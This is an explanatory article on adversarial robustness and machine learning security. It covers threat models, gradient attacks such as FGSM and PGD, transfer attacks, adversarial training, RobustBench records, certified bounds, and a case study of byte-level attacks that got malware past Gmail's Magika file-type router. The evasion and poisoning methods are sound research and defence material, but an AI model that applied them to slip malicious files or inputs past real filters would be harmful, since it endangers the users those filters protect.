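# Adversarial robustness and the security of machine learning systems

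## What robustness, security and privacy mean, and the argument that links them

Machine learning is a way of writing software in which the rules come from examples. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect thousands of emails that people have labeled as spam or legitimate, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the filter's labels mostly match theirs. The result is a trained model, which is a function that takes an input, here an email, and returns an output, here a label. The labeled emails are its training data, and the adjusted numbers are its parameters.

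Robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs, its training data or its other parts. Adversarial robustness is robustness to disturbances chosen by someone who wants the system to fail. Security is resilience against the harm people can do by manipulating a system or gaining illegal access to its parts. Spam filters, malware scanners and face-recognition locks all have people working against them, so a model with poor robustness often makes the system insecure. But inferring insecurity from poor robustness takes several steps, and some of them concern things outside the model.

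### The model and the system around it

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to organize the field, describes a model in use as part of a four-stage process. Sensors or databases supply raw data, software turns the data into the features that the model uses, the model produces an output, and another system or a person acts on it. In a self-driving car, the camera takes a picture, the model processes the pixels and outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, or earlier, by tampering with the collection of training data.

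Security analysis begins by identifying the things worth protecting, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls assets. The paper uses the term security goals for requirements whose violation compromises an asset. An image classifier that misreads stop signs on a researcher's laptop compromises no asset, but the same classifier, with the same parameters, could endanger people in a car.

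### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally groups its goals under these three headings. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the same for AI and reserves the word "secure" for systems that can maintain all three by preventing unauthorised access and use.

Confidentiality means that information stays with the people entitled to it. One attack on it is model extraction, also known as model stealing. The attacker sends many inputs to someone else's model, records the outputs, and trains a copy on the input-output pairs. The copy can be valuable because the original may be the owner's main intellectual property.

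Integrity means that an attacker cannot decide what the system outputs. Evasion violates integrity. For example, a spammer can get a message past a filter by misspelling the words that the filter associates with spam and adding a few words that are common in ordinary mail.

Availability means that legitimate users can use the system. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the availability of SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail. The attacker sends spam padded with everyday words. Once the filter trains on these messages, it associates those words with spam and starts blocking normal email. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

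These headings overlap. Papernot and colleagues point out that attacks on integrity and on availability often use the same methods, and that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation, because users lose access to the whole system. "Privacy" causes more confusion. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) counts any attack that obtains confidential information from a classifier as a privacy violation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current catalogue of attacks, confirms that the field tends to use "privacy" where the rest of cybersecurity would use "confidentiality", for both a model's parameters and its training data. Privacy of training data is a narrower concept, the degree to which a model and its outputs avoid revealing the records the model was trained on. An attacker can therefore copy a model, which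 breaches confidentiality, without learning anything about the people in those records.

### Threat models

Security can be assessed only against a specified attacker, and a threat model describes that attacker. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, builds a threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal includes how specific the attacker's aim is: a spammer may need one particular message to arrive, or may be content if any of a thousand variants does. Capability covers what the attacker can access or change. Some attackers can insert training records, some can only alter the inputs they submit themselves, and some can only send queries and read the replies.

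The terms white-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data, design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and uses at most the model's answers to queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

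Biggio and Roli insist that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know whether it examines a program's code or watches the program run, because adding code that never executes doesn't affect a detector that watches the program run. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, develop an attack against it, and then try that attack on the real target. Because this method, called a transfer attack, is possible, keeping a model's details secret protects it less than one might expect.

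Security researchers assume a well-informed opponent. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) adopts Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that the strength of a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Barreno and colleagues likewise prefer to overestimate the attacker. A successful white-box attack therefore shows how much harm is possible rather than how much is likely. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and regard black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box access is sometimes realistic, though, because companies ship compressed models inside phone apps, and an attacker with a phone may be able to reverse-engineer them.

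### Two starting points

Biggio and Roli date research on attacks against learning systems to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording got spam past simple filters and left the message readable. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues studied attacks on network intrusion detectors. They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, whether the target is one input or a broad class, and whether the result is a missed intrusion or so many errors that administrators switch the detector off. Researchers in this tradition start with an attacker who has a purpose, and the model's errors matter to them insofar as they serve that purpose.

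The work that made adversarial examples famous began as an attempt to understand what deep neural networks learn from images. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label a network gave it. They expected visible differences in the objects or the background, but found changes that people could hardly see.

Many later researchers concluded from this that an adversarial example has to be a tiny change to an ordinary input. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception, and for security they are right. A spammer has no reason to stop at the smallest edit that works, and will make larger edits, if possible, to get past the filter by a wider margin. Minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is. To assess security, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, from no disturbance up to the most that the attacker could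 manage. The curves for two models can cross, so the model that is more accurate when there is no attack may be less accurate under a strong one.

### How software testers define robustness

Testers need something to measure. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning systems and wrote down a definition for each property that a test might examine. They begin with correctness, E, the probability that the system gives the right label to an input drawn from the data it will meet in future. Robustness is then the correctness that a disturbance takes away:

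r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

S is the system, and δ(S) is the same system after a disturbance to its data, its learning program or the underlying software library. If a spam filter labels 98% of mail correctly, but only 71% once spammers start misspelling words, its r is 0.27. A less accurate filter that drops from 90% to 88% has an r of 0.02. A larger r therefore means a less robust system, the reverse of what the name suggests. A filter that labelled mail by tossing a fair coin would have an r of zero, because no disturbance could make it less accurate, so r means little without the original accuracy, E(S). The value of r also depends on which disturbance is chosen. The same filter may lose almost no accuracy to accidental typing errors and a great deal to deliberate ones.

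For adversarial robustness Zhang and colleagues give a stricter definition, which applies to one input at a time. A model h is locally robust at an input x if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ δ

Every input within distance δ of x must get the same label as x. The number δ is the perturbation budget, which other authors usually write as epsilon. The subscript p specifies the measure of distance. With p = 2 it is straight-line distance, with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single element, such as one pixel, and with p = 0 it is the number of elements that differ.

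Whereas r is an average over many inputs, local robustness fails if even one x′ within the limit changes the model's label. This suits security, because an attacker may need only one such input. But the definition requires only that the label stay the same, not that it be correct, so a model that consistently labels a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign passes. It also doesn't cover changes larger than δ, a limit that the tester chooses and an attacker can exceed.

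They define security as the system's resilience against harm, danger or loss caused by manipulation of, or illegal access to, its machine learning components. Unlike the formula for r, this definition includes both harm and an intruder. For privacy they adopt differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one training record barely changes the probability of any result of training.

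### From low robustness to insecurity

Zhang and colleagues write that security and robustness are closely related, and that a system with low robustness "may be insecure". They argue that a system may be more vulnerable to adversarial attack at prediction time if its model resists disturbances to its inputs poorly, and may also be open to data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data to change how the model behaves, if the model resists disturbances to that data poorly.

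The argument is sound within its limits, and it is nearly true by definition when an attacker chooses the disturbances. It is weaker when the evidence of robustness comes from accidental disturbances. An attacker picks the most harmful disturbance, so a good result under random noise is poor evidence that a model will withstand attack. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment by Biggio and others in which an attacker degraded a standard binary classifier by flipping about 40% of its training labels at random. Flipping about 30% did comparable damage when the attacker prioritised examples that the model classified with confidence.

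Zhang and colleagues add that low robustness is only one cause of insecurity, and model stealing is another. A thief can copy a model by querying it with ordinary inputs. The model answers them correctly and nothing disturbs it, so r stays at zero. The theft can also help with evasion, because the attacker can use the stolen copy to develop a transfer attack against the original. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless restrict their survey to security problems that stem from robustness and treat the two subjects together. That is a reasonable way to organise a survey of tests, but it does not mean that a robustness test is a security test.

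### What the word "may" covers

Zhang and colleagues do not spell out when low robustness does make a system insecure. The following list goes beyond their text. It is a proposal that draws on the security literature, not a finding from it. A weakness in a model becomes a weakness in the system when all of these hold for the same attack:

1. The model mishandles some input that the attacker could use.
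2. The attacker can find that input.
3. The attacker can deliver it to the model.
4. The attacker gains from the error.
5. Nothing else in the system stops the result.

For an attack on training, "input" means a training record, or a batch of them.

A highly accurate model can still make errors that an attacker can exploit. Papernot and colleagues note that the standard theory of learning guarantees only a low *average* loss. A model can score almost perfectly and still be wrong throughout regions of the input space that ordinary data seldom reach, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs from those regions. Not every error is useful to an attacker, though. Altered malware must still run, and altered spam must still make sense to its reader. Image classifiers will give confident labels to random noise, but Papernot and colleagues think this matters little for security, since people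 would not put the noise in any of the model's classes.

A failed attack may reflect a poor search for inputs as well as a robust model, as an example from Biggio and Roli shows. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked for 0.025% of the malicious files, and they conjectured that the model was robust because it was nonlinear. Biggio and colleagues then devised an attack on nonlinear models that computes the direction in which changing the input most affects the output. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable, which meant their first attack had missed inputs that worked.

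An attacker's ability to deliver malicious data to a model depends heavily on the setting. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, treats the limits on an attacker as specific to each application. An attacker may control every packet that leaves a computer, but routers can alter the packets or their timing. Someone who wants to mistrain a spam filter needs it to retrain on the doctored messages before the real spam campaign starts. Physical obstacles can be weaker than they look. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed the printouts, and found that an object-recognition model still misclassified them.

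Whether an attacker gains from a system's errors is easy to overlook because experiments assume it. A virus author profits when a scanner fails to detect the virus. In an example from Barreno and colleagues in 2010, an unscrupulous merchant profits when an intrusion detector blocks a competitor's customers. Many other errors benefit nobody. Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers' aims may not match those researchers assume in their models.

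Vassilev and colleagues observe that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. A misread traffic sign makes a car speed up only if the car acts on the model's output without checking it against anything else.

Better robustness removes errors that an attacker could use, or makes them harder to find. It does not change whether the attacker can deliver an input to the model, what they would gain from an error, or what other safeguards the system has. Engineers can often change these without modifying the model.

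Even when the list holds, repairing the model may not help, because the attacker may have an easier route. By 2005 many mail systems had classifiers that read the text of each message, and spammers had spent years misspelling words to get past them. Then they put the message in an attached picture. A classifier perfectly robust to misspelling would not have helped, because there was no text for it to read. The easier route may not involve machine learning. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience points out that some of the risks to AI systems are identical to those of any other software.

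In a hypothetical case, a law firm and a warehouse each install a door lock that recognises the faces of staff. The law firm's model is so fragile that a pair of patterned glasses, easily printed at home, makes it mistake a stranger for a partner. But the lock also requires a staff card, and a receptionist sits just inside, so the stranger still can't get in. The warehouse has paid for a better model that no glasses can fool, but its lock opens for any device on the guest Wi-Fi that sends the command given in the manual.

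## How a small change to an image reverses a classifier's prediction

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. The classifier computes a score for every label from this list and outputs the label with the highest score. The search for minimal changes mentioned earlier comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013; conference version 2014).

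For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in straight-line distance, that makes the classifier output l for x + r. No formula gives this r for a deep network, so they used a numerical search to minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives a label a high probability. The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises outputs other than l. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the researchers varied it to keep the change small.

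"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" describes a search for small changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. The search worked for every network and picture tested. It made AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich", with an average change of less than 1% of the brightness range. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, although a person could hardly read the digits.

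In the same year, Biggio and colleagues published the gradient attack that later exposed weaknesses in the PDF malware detectors. Both groups had found that searching for a harmful change works far better than trying changes at random.

### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples were rare inputs that random sampling would almost never find. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they are common and that a single calculation is enough to find one.

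An attacker can find the change to make with the same kind of calculation used to train the network. Training calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. These rates make up the gradient, and training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, calculate the rate for each number in the image, and move those numbers in the direction that raises the loss.

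Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on a picture x whose correct label is y. Let g₁, g₂, … gₙ be the slopes for the n numbers in the picture. If the attacker adds a small change η, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker also needs a limit on the change. Goodfellow and colleagues used the maximum norm, the p = ∞ distance from the previous section, so no single number may change by more than ε. This limit makes the problem easy, because the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is to add ε, and where it is negative, to subtract ε. In one line,

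η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method. It requires the parameters, so it is a white-box attack, but it needs only one gradient calculation where the earlier search needed many.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested it on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, the approximation above gives the exact worst case. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits. For a photograph and a much larger network, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the prediction, which is about the smallest difference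 an ordinary image file can record.

### Why small changes add up

Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs that computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and outputs "cat" if s is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture has a score of 1.0. It is a cat with a margin of 1.0.

An attacker who may change each input by 0.02 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change takes only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 off the score, but all 10,000 changes lower it. The score drops by 2.0, from 1.0 to −1.0, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a cat. Changes of slightly more than 0.01 would have been enough.

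If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, each change still moves the score by 0.0002, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical total movement (the standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The margin is fifty times that, so a tester could run this picture through the classifier with millions of different noise patterns and never see an error.

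Accuracy under random noise does not measure resistance to an attacker, even when the noise is as large as the attack. The worst-case attack moves the classifier's score by an amount proportional to the number of input values n, while random noise moves it by an amount proportional to √n. The attack is therefore √n times as effective as the noise, which is 10 times for 100 input values and 100 times for 10,000.

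Training a classifier on random noise does little to protect it from these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with added random noise as large as the changes an attacker would make. Those networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the attacked images, about as many as a network trained without noise.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above. This explains how tiny changes add up, but it is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly on a common kind of network, which is made of many linear pieces. It reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, and that the network's output bends more along the attack's direction than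 along a random one.

For an attacker, the bending means that the slopes at the original picture go out of date as the picture changes. The remedy is to take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues. Its usual form is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in which the change after step t is

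δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ₋₁, y)))

L is the loss, α is the size of one step, and "proj" limits the total change to each number to at most ε. The attacker starts from a random change within that limit. A common setting is ε = 8/255 with steps of 2/255. Image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this setting lets the attacker change each one by up to eight levels.

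### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can't calculate its gradient, but Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples for one network often fool another. They trained two small digit classifiers of different sizes and made adversarial examples for the larger one. The smaller one got 20.3% of these wrong, though it made no errors on images altered by larger random noise. The 20.3% figure probably understates the danger, because they made each adversarial change just large enough to fool the larger network.

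Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the direction of the change. An adversarial example only has to lie far enough along a direction that raises the loss, not at a particular point. Networks that learn the same task learn similar weights, so they share many of these directions. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier's weights agree in sign with the first one's for 80% of the inputs. The attack on the first classifier then lowers the second one's score by 2.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, which is still enough to overturn a margin of 1.0.

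Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models because the models behave in similar, linear ways. They gave a linear classifier examples made to fool a deep network. When both models misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear model matched the deep network's wrong label in only 54.3% of such cases. Similar linear behaviour seems to account for much of the transfer, though the researchers say it doesn't account for all of it.

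### Adversarial training

Since noise doesn't prepare a network for attacks, the obvious alternative is to train it on attacks. In adversarial training, the computer attacks each training picture using the network's current parameters, and then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the attacked picture correctly. The attacks change as the network improves. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard mathematical form, a minimum-maximum problem:

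min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no element of δ exceeds ε

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss of the network f_θ on a given image. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss under those worst-case changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice defenders approximate the solution with a few steps of PGD.

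In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report results for two networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and the other trained adversarially at 8/255. They attacked both with an automated version of PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as horses and ships.

| Largest change to any brightness value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
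|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |

Biggio and Roli warned about accuracy curves that cross like these. The ordinary network is almost ten points more accurate when nobody attacks it, but 32 points less accurate once an attacker may change each value by a single level. The second network's protection is also limited, and its accuracy fell to only 11.97% at 16/255, twice the limit it was trained for.

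Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that one step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, mostly because the computer has to run a ten-step attack first.

Training against the one-step attack takes much less computation than training against a multi-step attack, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a network trained on fast gradient sign examples at 8/255. It classified 84.89% of ordinary pictures correctly, but 0.00% under a stronger attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but has no defence against attacks that take several steps. A network trained the same way at half that limit,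 4/255, still classified 61.58% correctly under the stronger attack.

### The record, and what it costs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models under the same attack, AutoAttack. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10 and limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255. AutoAttack combines four methods: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. An image counts toward a model's score only if all four fail.

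In a copy of the table from late 2020, an ordinary network had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under attack. Under attack, the model from Madry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy, and the leading model had about 66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses a later snapshot with 98 defended models. The best, from Amini and colleagues, had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.63% on unaltered pictures. None of the 98 is more recent than 2024, so a better model may exist outside the table. The best defence in the table still fails on about a quarter of the attacked pictures, in a task with ten classes and changes that people mostly don't notice.

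Amini and colleagues set their record by adding a filter inside a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained to 73.71% accuracy under attack. That training used 500 million samples, most of them synthetic pictures from image generators, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The filter replaces any internal value that is close to its usual average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average contribute little to the correct answer but can be exploited by an attacker. Adding the filter requires only one pass through the training pictures, so nearly all the computing went into the original network.

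More computing power would make classifiers more robust, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what they had used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figures could easily be wrong, but they would have to be too high by an enormous factor for scaling alone to be practical.

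To find out why the curve stops short of 100%, they also examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to label them. The team judged 727 invalid, meaning that the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Assuming that people would label the rest of the test set correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The three human raters are a small sample and not very independent, but some of the published examples are convincing. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

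The definition of local robustness given earlier has a flaw. When the limit is 8/255, some images within it no longer show the same thing as the original, so a model that correctly changes its prediction for them counts as less robust.

Defended models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, but this gets less attention than their accuracy under attack. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the gap is about the same (7.9 points) without them. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy by more than these figures show, since some of the defended models had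 extra training data that their counterparts lacked.

Even the record-holding defended model misclassifies about 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison. Switching from the undefended model to the defended one would therefore produce nearly thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images. That increase may be acceptable for a system under constant attack of exactly this kind, but for many others it outweighs the added protection.

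### Why many defences failed

Like the PDF malware detector, other defences have looked good because they were tested with weak attacks. In the 2020 copy of RobustBench, four published defences kept less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and two of those had appeared at leading conferences.

One common cause is a defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Suppose the owner of the linear cat classifier rounds its score to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the picture now almost never changes the rounded score, so the slopes it gives are zero. The fast gradient sign method then changes nothing, and a tester who relies on it will report that the classifier resists every attack. But the picture that lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.0 still fools the classifier, and an attacker can find it by ignoring the rounding or by using a transfer attack. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and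 Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients and broke a series of recent defences that relied on it. Most of the designers hadn't known that their defences did so.

They concluded that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works and is trying to beat it. RobustBench's maintainers consider adaptive attacks valuable but too slow and too specific to each defence to standardise, so they use a fixed attack and restrict the kinds of model that may enter.

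The current record leaves some doubt because the people who tested the defence also invented it. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their filter hides gradients, but it still helped against a black-box attack, which doesn't need gradients. They also designed an adaptive attack to steer around the filter. On a small network, this attack reduced accuracy only from 55.50% to 55.26%, compared with 51.56% without the filter. These are the right tests, but they report the adaptive attack for the small network, not for the record holder. Someone with more reason to break the filter might do better. The doubt mostly concerns the last 1.5 or so percentage points of the record, because the underlying network had already scored 73.71% without the filter.

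One easily checked sign of a bad test is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so this result means something is wrong with the white-box attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, compares the two kinds of attack before its main evaluation. It also attacks each model under several measures of distance, since a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

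Weaker attacks are still useful for comparing how sensitive models are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers on several qualities. AutoAttack pushed nearly all the undefended ones below 10% accuracy, too low to tell them apart, so the study used a weaker mixture of one-step and iterated attacks. The resulting scores don't measure security, because an attacker has no reason to choose a weaker attack.

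### Tests and proofs

A model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true robustness, because an untried attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. A certified bound gives a lower limit, because it is a mathematical proof that no change within a certain distance alters the label.

For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. Changes of up to 0.02 per input can move the score by at most 2.0, so none of them can reverse the prediction for a picture with a score of 2.5. Deep networks have no formula this simple, but one approach is to design the network so that its scores can't change by more than a known amount per unit of change in the input, and then compare the largest possible change in score with the margin.

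Randomised smoothing is another approach, and it works with almost any classifier. The owner makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that wins the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies (more than half) vote for the winner, then no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in straight-line distance can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. The proof relies on overlap. Shifting the picture a short way shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds have so much in common that the vote can't change by much.

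Smoothing can prove robustness with random noise, even though noise failed as a test, because it uses much more noise and counts how often the label changes. Noise with σ = 0.5 on each of the 10,000 inputs moves the cat's score by about 0.5. The margin of 1.0 is twice that, so about 97.7% of the noisy copies are still classified as cats, and the certified radius is R = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The smallest successful attack changes each input by just over 0.01, so its straight-line length is just over √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. The certified radius therefore matches the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For deep networks it is usually smaller than that distance, so a picture without a certificate may still be safe.

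Smoothing requires the owner to run the classifier many times for each picture, and heavy noise makes the classifier less accurate. Because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate can also be wrong, with a small probability that the owner can choose in advance.

The certified distances tend to be short. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiably robust image classifier and also tests it with AutoAttack at a straight-line distance of 36/255, about 0.14. On the main RobustBench table, an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, which allows a straight-line distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times as far.

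## How a fragile file-type model weakened Gmail's malware filter

In Gmail, a wrong label from a small neural network could keep the right scanner from examining a malicious attachment, whereas a wrong label from a RobustBench model has no further consequences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used an attack on that network to get a malicious attachment delivered by email, then worked with Google's engineers on a defence. They did the work at Google and Google DeepMind, and several of them had helped create the network.

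### The model that routes attachments

Gmail checks attachments for malware in three stages. A fast program first compares the file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If nothing matches, a second stage identifies the file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program. The file then goes to a scanner that specialises in malware in that type of file. These scanners are slow, and Gmail's filter handles hundreds of billions of files a week, so running every scanner on every file would take too much computing power.

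The second stage only routes files to scanners, but a mistake there can send a malicious PDF to a scanner designed for Windows programs, which may miss the malware.

Identifying a file's type is hard because anyone can rename a file, and nothing inside it reliably indicates its type. Traditional tools look for patterns that experts have written by hand, and small changes to a file can defeat them. In an example from *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), the standard Unix tool "file" labels a line of JavaScript as plain text unless someone removes the spaces around an equals sign.

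Magika, the model they built instead, is a neural network trained on 24 million examples to distinguish 113 file types. Every file is a sequence of bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Magika reads 1,536 of them, 512 each from the start, middle and end of the file. Because this number is fixed, large files take no longer than small ones. The model takes about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor.

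Magika had an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million test files, while the best existing tool scored 88% on the types it supports. F1 combines how often a tool is right when it names a type with the share of files of that type that it finds. On PowerShell scripts, a kind of program common on Windows, Magika scored 99% and "file" scored 1%.

Google had good reasons to use Magika, its file-type model. *Magika* (2024), which announced the model's public release, reports that it identified file types 50% more accurately than the company's earlier hand-written rules. The model let Google send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents, and cut the share of unidentified files to 3%. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day Magika sends Microsoft Office scanners several million files that the older methods would have left unscanned.

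None of these figures measures robustness. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files people submit, they excluded any that an antivirus program had flagged, because malware is more likely to be disguised as another file type. This was a sensible way to get correct labels, but it means the 99% mostly describes files that nobody had tried to disguise. The researchers also warned that because the model was public, attackers might fool Magika with small changes to a file, and that making it resilient would take significant work. Gmail used Magika alongside older type detectors but came to depend on it for some file types.

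### How few bytes it takes

The public model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues suspected this, and the way Gmail handled their test files supported it. An attacker could therefore download the model and develop a white-box attack on their own computer, without sending Gmail anything until it worked.

The gradient attacks in the previous section make many tiny changes. This works for pixels, because a slightly brighter pixel looks almost the same, but not for bytes, because adding one to a byte may give it an unrelated meaning. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted a method that Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 for attacking language models. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising changes, runs the model on many of them, keeps the one that pushes it furthest towards a wrong answer, and repeats from the altered file. Trying more than about 8,000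 candidates at each step helped little.

The initial test of the attack used 1,130 files, ten of each type, and did not require altered files to still open. Changing fewer than three bytes made Magika misclassify over half of the files, and changing five made it misclassify 90%.

A real attacker needs a file that still works, so in the next test the researchers changed only bytes that the program opening the file ignores, such as comments. They tried seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of changes, the attack always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

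The test files came from Magika's own test set, so most were presumably harmless stand-ins for malware. The only files the researchers confirmed as still-working malware were those in their later demonstration on Gmail. Neither point weakens the result much, because Magika identifies a file's type, not whether it is malicious. But the 90% figure is how often Magika misidentifies altered files, and Gmail may stop some of those files in other ways.

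### What a count of bytes measures

The number of changed bytes is the p = 0 distance described in the first section. Limiting distance makes sense in tests on images for two reasons that don't apply to malware. A large change to an image can alter its correct label, because a person decides what the picture shows, and a person looking at the picture may notice that something is wrong. A program that steals passwords is malicious however many of its bytes differ from the original, and its victim never looks at the bytes.

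Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, likewise warn that the distance limits from image research may have no practical meaning in other applications. A single misplaced byte can stop a Windows program from running, even though it is a tiny change by any such measure.

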